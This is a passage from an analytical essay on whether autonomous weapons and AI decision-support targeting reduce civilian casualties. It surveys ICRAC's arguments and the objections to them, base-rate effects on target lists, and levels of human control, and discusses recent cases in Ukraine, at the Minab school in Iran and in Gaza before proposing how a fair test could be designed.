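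Drone pilots don't fit the theory well. They worked at consoles in Nevada, thousands of miles from the people they killed, and could go home to dinner with their children. According to some reports, this contrast was causing a new kind of battle stress, which people who had stopped caring would presumably not suffer. Sharkey's chapter contains no figures showing that remote pilots fire more readily than others, and in 2010 he called their disengagement "alleged". A fully autonomous weapon would have no pilot to feel stress or indifference. Any reluctance would have to come from whoever launched it, who might never see the person it killed.

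### From the scientists' call to the 2017 memorandum

Three years after Sharkey's article, ICRAC collected the signatures of 272 experts in computing, AI, robotics and related fields from 37 countries. Its announcement, *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (2013), lists Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern machine learning, among them. In *The Scientists' Call*, which ICRAC released that October, the signatories asked for a ban on developing and deploying weapons that decide by themselves to use force. They questioned whether such weapons could meet the legal requirements "in the absence of clear scientific evidence" that robots had the necessary abilities or were likely to have them in the foreseeable future. This is the argument from the burden of proof again, and good enough evidence would answer it. The signatories also worried that robots would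 obscure who was responsible for a death and that the algorithms of opposing forces would interact unpredictably, problems that better classifiers would not solve.

In its *Memorandum for delegates at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2017), ICRAC said that some autonomous weapons would not be precise at all. For example, a swarm of hobby drones, each with a heat sensor and a small explosive, could attack everything at body temperature. ICRAC accepted that other autonomous weapons might be more precise than any current weapon, but it held that accuracy and the use of force against a legitimate target were "two separate issues".

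It then argued that the more sophisticated a weapon is, the more human control is feasible and therefore legally required. The law requires commanders to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, both before and during an attack, using all the information available to them. A weapon with good sensors gathers information throughout its flight. Its commander therefore cannot stop monitoring it after launch, as he might with an unguided bomb, because he would be ignoring information he could have used.

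This argument works only while the data can reach the commander. If an enemy jams the link, it may no longer be feasible for the commander to use the data, and jamming is one of the main reasons designers want autonomy. ICRAC could answer that a commander who sends out a weapon built to work without a link has chosen to give up the data, but it is less clear whether the law forbids that choice.

Suppose, though, that machines did one day obey the law better than people. ICRAC did not concede this, but gave three reasons why war would still be no more humane:

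- letting machines make life-or-death decisions denies the dignity of the people they kill;
- it relieves fighters of the moral burden of killing, and so trivializes the decision;
- a machine without anger is also without compassion, which sometimes leads a soldier to spare someone he could lawfully kill.

The first reason is compatible with the casualty claim because it doesn't concern the number of deaths. The second repeats the disengagement theory and has the same gap in evidence. The third does bear on casualties, since the law permits some incidental civilian deaths and a compassionate commander may call off a lawful attack.

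### Labels, tests and speed

By 2025 armies were using AI to propose targets, mostly in decision-support systems where people still approved each attack. ICRAC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General* (April 2025) deals with AI-enabled targeting.

Developers train such software on examples of people, buildings, vehicles and "patterns of life" that someone has already classified. ICRAC objected that the categories were vague. They included "operatives" and "affiliates" of groups whose own boundaries were often not clearly defined. Software can match labels like these almost perfectly and still pick out the wrong people. If analysts label as an affiliate anyone who often telephones a militia's office, a system that finds every such person is highly accurate by its developers' measure, even if one of those people is the militia's caterer. Sharkey had found in 2009 that programmers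 lacked a definition of "civilian". Machine learning lets them build a system without one, but the labels it learns from are still vague.

ICRAC also saw a change in how armies find enemies. Soldiers are supposed to recognize a threat from what a person is visibly doing, but armies that use profiling search a whole population's data for people who resemble past suspects. The CIA had already done something similar in its "signature strikes", which Sharkey mentioned in 2012. The agency chose targets by their pattern of behaviour, sometimes without knowing who they were.

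Searching a whole population creates a statistical difficulty even when every label is right. As an illustration, take 1,000 people of whom 20 are fighters, and a classifier that is right 95% of the time about each group. It flags 19 of the 20 fighters. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 980 civilians, which is 49 people. Of the 68 people on the list, 72% are civilians. The table gives the result for the same classifier in other places:

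| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilian share of the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% |

The software would look excellent in a test on the mixture in the bottom row, and an army could then use it in a town that resembles the top row. An accuracy figure is therefore little guide to who will be on the list unless one knows how many fighters there are. But the same arithmetic applies to people. A soldier who was right 90% of the time would flag 18 of the 20 fighters and 98 civilians, which is worse than the machine, so the example doesn't show that humans would do better.

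Asaro discussed testing when he delivered ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) in May. Up-to-date data from a war zone is hard to get, and a system trained on last year's conflict may fail in this one. Developers therefore have to update the system often, but each substantial update can break something that used to work. They have to verify the system again after each one, with methods that ICRAC said did not yet exist, "if they are possible at all". A good test result may therefore apply to a version the army no longer uses.

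If software lists targets faster than people can examine them, their approval, the remaining check, means little, and a decision-support system is then not far from an autonomous weapon. ICRAC added that armies justified the speed by the need for a "decision advantage" over opponents who were speeding up for the same reason, and it called this reasoning circular.

Asaro told the UN meeting that autonomous weapons create an "illusion" of precision and were likely to cause more civilian harm. He cited the extensive use of AI in current conflicts as evidence, but said only that it indicated the promise of less harm might be wrong. Most of that evidence concerned systems with people still in the loop. His forecast is therefore stronger than the evidence for it, and the casualty claim has the same problem.

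ICRAC's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), which he delivered on the same day, allowed more than the group had in 2013. Regulated weapons could autonomously attack military objects such as vehicles and installations, provided that humans could safely supervise them. They could not directly attack people, or civilian objects that an enemy was using. This is close to Canning's proposal that machines should target machines, which Sharkey had rejected partly because the person using the targeted weapon would usually die too. ICRAC now accepted that people inside a tank might die, and held that this is morally different from targeting a person.

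According to the statement, any life lost by an algorithm's decision is "by definition, taken arbitrarily". If that is right, no casualty figures could justify letting a machine decide to kill, but this argument gives no reason to expect more deaths.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The Red Cross shared the doubts about precision. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 paper, it noted that promoters of new weapons often call them more humane and more precise, but replied that the most technologically sophisticated conflicts had brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". That observation alone doesn't show whether the technology or commanders' orders caused the devastation. The Red Cross wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest by type of target,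 area, duration and scale of use. Unlike a minimum standard of accuracy, a limit on scale would address the danger that precise weapons lead to more attacks.

It hoped that the CCW's review conference in November would open treaty negotiations, and seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed this. The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. Magnus Løvold of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, described the conference's last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a promise to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

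On 21 November the states agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference's president, Julien Thoni, said the work should settle which weapons states can forbid under humanitarian law and which they can regulate, The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that ICRAC helped found in 2013, called the mandate "watered-down". The states will again have to agree by consensus on the outcome of the talks, including whether it is binding.

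## Objections, and what tests and recent wars show

Some of the best objections to the technical case against autonomous weapons came from ICRAC's own members. Mark Gubrud presented the first version of the Berlin statement in 2010. About two years later he wrote *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay that ICRAC published without endorsing. He wanted a ban, but he did not think the existing laws of war could justify one.

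### The standard of comparison

Gubrud pointed out that soldiers cannot always tell civilians from combatants either, for example when there is smoke in the way or a figure in the shadows while someone is firing. Nobody expects perfection of a soldier then, so Gubrud saw no reason to demand it of a machine. He took a similar view of proportionality. A commander judging what is "excessive" has little to go on except earlier examples and the knowledge that someone may review his decision. A programmer could store the examples in a database, and people could review the machine's decisions too. A commander who knew a weapon's limits might accept the risk that it would misjudge a situation, as he accepts that risk with his own troops.

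How good a weapon looks then depends on what it replaces. Gubrud imagined an army about to drop a 500-pound bomb on a building that might have civilians inside. A robot that could recognize people carrying weapons, or one known individual, would probably do less harm, even if it sometimes made mistakes. He also imagined a missile that examines its target in the last split second and diverts to open ground if it detects people. No operator could react in that time. The missile would in effect be deciding whether to kill, and a ban that covered it would cost lives. (A treaty could get round this by letting machines call off attacks but not start them.)

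People also choose the comparison to suit their view of the war. Gubrud noted that people who thought the American drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen were necessary might compare them with the saturation bombing of the Second World War, while those who doubted this were more likely to compare them with commando raids or with no attack at all.

Sparrow, one of ICRAC's founders, conceded in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons are not "inherently indiscriminate". He thought it unlikely that machines could apply the rules properly against insurgents or infantry in towns for the foreseeable future. But few civilians are around when submarines or fighter aircraft attack each other, and tanks look different from cars on radar and infrared. In a limited area, he wrote, robots might even tell lawful from unlawful targets of these kinds more reliably than people do. They could still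 make mistakes at sea, because a warship that has lost its guns or needs its whole crew to stay afloat is no longer a lawful target, but may look on radar like one that can still fight.

Sparrow argued that doing better than soldiers would not be enough. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by pointing to others who kill three. Because soldiers can refrain from such killings, the right standard might be perfection, and Sparrow thought that only someone who cared solely about the final number of dead could accept less. But all weapons go wrong at some rate. Gunners know that some of their shells will land in the wrong place, and the law still lets them fire if they have taken proper care. Unless using a machine with a low error rate is negligent in itself, Sparrow's standard would seem to forbid artillery as well.

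Neither Gubrud nor Sparrow based his opposition on casualties. Gubrud wrote that if imprecision were the main worry, the answer would be to regulate the weapons and introduce them slowly. He feared an arms race in which states gave up more and more control to systems that might trigger one another, until nobody was left to say "Enough". Sparrow objected on grounds of respect. Most people feel that exposing someone to being killed by a robot treats him "like vermin", and Sparrow thought such shared feelings partly determine what respect for an enemy requires, as they do for corpses. He admitted that an argument resting on convention was "(much) weaker" than critics might prefer.

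### The same weapon under human control

The autonomous robot seems likely to harm fewer civilians than a 500-pound bomb, but an army that can build it can often build one that a person steers through the same cameras. Gubrud recognized that comparing these two robots might lead to a different conclusion. He also recognized that remote control has limits, since an enemy can jam the link and a very small robot may be unable to send back enough video. Where the link works, civilians benefit from the robot's precision either way, so anyone who claims that autonomy reduces casualties has to show that removing the operator saves more lives.

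Sharkey tried to say what kind of human control would protect people. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), which built on his 2016 chapter *Staying in the loop*, he ranked five levels:

| Level | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses from a list of targets that a program provides | Acceptable if there is real deliberation |
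| 3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the program's attack | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Takes no part | Unacceptable |

Level 3 keeps a human in the loop, so in rejecting it Sharkey was rejecting much of what armies might call human control. His reasons came from psychology. Fast, automatic reasoning suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for an enemy, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. People also tend to accept what a computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. Sharkey cited an experiment by M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate. A short time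 to veto makes this worse. His example was the American Patriot missile system, which shot down two allied aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

This evidence shows that approval is a poor safeguard against the computer's mistakes, but not that it leads to more mistakes overall. Suppose a program wrongly labels 4 sites in 100 as military, and the officers approving its suggestions catch only one of them, leaving three errors. If analysts working alone would have got 8 wrong, the biased officers and their program still do better. Supporting Sharkey's ranking therefore requires figures for the whole process, including the cases where the computer is right.

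He also set a very high standard for the commander, who should have "full contextual and situational awareness" when the attack begins, notice changes since it was planned, think actively about it, have time to deliberate, and be able to stop it quickly. Few commanders have such full awareness, and Gubrud's point about perfection applies here too. In a paper for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) made the levels more flexible by proposing "if-then" rules, under which the mission, the place and the way the weapon works determine how much human control the law requires. Such rules could allow a ship's missile defences more automation than a weapon used in a town.

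### What machines can recognize

Sharkey wrote in 2009 that sensors might show that something was human, but little else. That is no longer true. Current AI models can describe a photographed street in detail, including what people are carrying and what they appear to be doing. Machine learning also doesn't need the written definition of "civilian" that he said was missing. Of the three things he said machines lacked, sensing has improved most clearly. A model that can recognize a funeral also has at least some of the common sense he had in mind.

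Objects are harder to identify in battlefield images than in ordinary photographs. According to 2024 Pentagon data, cited by Air Force Times in its coverage of the Iran war, the American targeting software Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, its accuracy fell below 30%. The field moves fast, so these figures are not a reliable guide to what the software can do now, but they show how much results can depend on test conditions.

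The tests also measure how well a program recognizes objects, not how well it recognizes civilians. Researchers can test whether a program finds tanks using only pictures in which someone has marked the tanks. For civilians, they would also need to know who the people in the pictures were, and someone would usually have to find that out afterwards from other evidence. Even a high score for recognizing a "person", "vehicle" or "weapon" therefore leaves compliance with the rule of distinction largely untested, except where uniforms or the type of machine show whether a target is military.

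### Drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have used machine vision on a large scale to guide drones in the last part of their flight. An operator chooses the target, and the drone then locks on and follows it, even if jamming cuts the operator's link. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon by the definition used here, because a person has selected the target. Both sides have begun to give drones more autonomy than this.

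On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which relayed an investigation by *The New York Times*, operators had sent the drone to that station, and software trained to recognize propane tanks was to pick the final target. The drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached the station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) gives the evidence that it was autonomous. The drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for an operator and transmitted no radio signals, and investigators found small Nvidia computers inside. These findings come from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is a party to the war, though the newspaper's reporters saw the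 computers in two other drones.

Sparrow doubted that this drone was fully autonomous. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he said that a person had chosen the station and decided to attack gas cylinders, and he compared the drone to the Harpy, which has hunted radars for years. The drone barely qualifies under the definition used here, because its software chose which object to attack after launch.

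The label matters less than the cause of the deaths. The immediate cause was a navigation failure, which better software would have prevented. But with better software, the drone would have hit its intended target, a propane tank at a petrol station in a city, and might well have killed more people. Most of the danger to civilians came from the men who chose that target.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) described Ukraine's best-known test, relaying a report in *New Scientist* that a Ukrainian manufacturer had confirmed sending ten autonomous quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut two years earlier, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. The drones killed two Russian soldiers. Another account, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), placed the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut. The drones were plainly autonomous weapons, but they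 did not distinguish soldiers from civilians. Their makers relied on there being no civilians in the area, the same condition that Sparrow's restricted settings depend on. A soldier trying to surrender would have been in as much danger as one who was fighting.

### The school at Minab and targeting in Gaza

The United States used software to propose targets on a much larger scale when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Maven, which was not an autonomous weapon, helped to choose them. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) described it as a decision-support program that identified the most important targets and helped to select weapons.

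On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media reported 182. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guards base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported from satellite images.

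A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, wrote that the mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the base had gone astray, and concluded that the Americans had aimed at the school building. If so, so many children died because the missiles were accurate. Sharkey had made the same point in 2012 about the Harpy and a radar on a school roof.

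The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so this account relies on officials who spoke to reporters. According to a Bloomberg account summarized by Chennamkulath (2026) in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the main military database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Some analysts had noticed changes there, including a playground and sports markings, but nobody had entered them in the database. The investigators also blamed hurried timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Three sources told CNN that the targeting platform had displayed alerts to re-verify old intelligence but that people had ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

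The sources disagree about how much to blame the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) noted Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site, but the retired general David Petraeus believed that a person had made the final decision. Officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, and the site appears to have been selected as a target in advance. A reviewer who saw only the old record would have had little reason to doubt it. Sharkey described this weakness in 2018, warning that people judge by the evidence in front of them and overlook what is missing. The commanders would probably have spared the school if they had met his first and fourth conditions, awareness of the target area and time to deliberate.

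Minab also gives some support to the other side. Signs of a school were visible from above, and software that compared recent pictures with the database might have flagged the mismatch. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argued that the failure was preventable because such platforms can already flag old data and call for newer images. US Central Command apparently drew a similar lesson. It has tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The government has said little in public. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the United States never targets civilians, and by June the government had officially acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the neighbouring base.

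Speed is only part of the explanation. Giving each of 1,000 targets an hour of careful review would take 1,000 hours, or 125 officers working one eight-hour shift. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can spare that many people. But armies have used the software mainly to produce more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that they were trying to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. This fits Sharkey's worry that better tools lead to more attacks, though the totals alone don't show how many strikes the United States would have made without Maven. People can also make equally deadly mistakes without AI. In one of Arkin's examples, the crew of the Vincennes killed 290 people in 1988.

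Israel's army has used an AI system called Lavender to select targets in Gaza, according to *+972 Magazine* reporting cited by Jacobin. Lavender is decision support too, but it proposes people as targets, so the problem of vague labels applies to it directly. Estimating how many civilian deaths in Gaza were due to the software would require knowing how often its labels were wrong, how many bystanders commanders were willing to kill for each target, and how many strikes they would not have ordered without it.

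### What a fair test would measure

Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. Without such checks, he said, "you can't say whether your tools are making things better or worse." A handful of disasters like those in Ukraine and Iran can show how particular people died, but not how often machines harm civilians or whether humans would do so more or less often.

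A fair test of whether autonomous weapons spare civilians would count dead and injured civilians, not hits or correct labels. It would compare an autonomous weapon with the same weapon, carrying the same sensors and explosive, controlled by a person who has time to think, so that the effect of a better bomb isn't attributed to autonomy. Both would have to be used on similar missions in similar places, with as many civilians nearby, and the cases would have to include wounded and surrendering soldiers and people who only look like fighters. Investigators independent of the army would have to establish who the dead were, using the same methods for both weapons.

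The comparison would also have to be large. Suppose people attack the wrong target 2% of the time and the machine 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 attacks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Iran campaign passed that number within its first month, so wars supply enough attacks, but investigating them is hard.

Running such an experiment on an inhabited town would be unethical, but an army could do part of it more safely. It could run the autonomous software in the background while human operators work, give it the same images, and record what it would have attacked. Investigators could later compare both sets of decisions with what they found on the ground. They would learn least about the places that only the software would have attacked, unless they investigated those too.

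A silent trial would not measure how autonomous weapons affect the number of attacks. To measure that, researchers would have to compare whole campaigns with similar military aims and count everyone killed, including those who died because a strike was easy enough to order. No two wars are alike, so the answer would remain uncertain. But a silent trial only requires building the software, not letting it fire. A ban on using autonomous weapons would permit that, while the ban on development that Sharkey wanted in 2012 probably would not.
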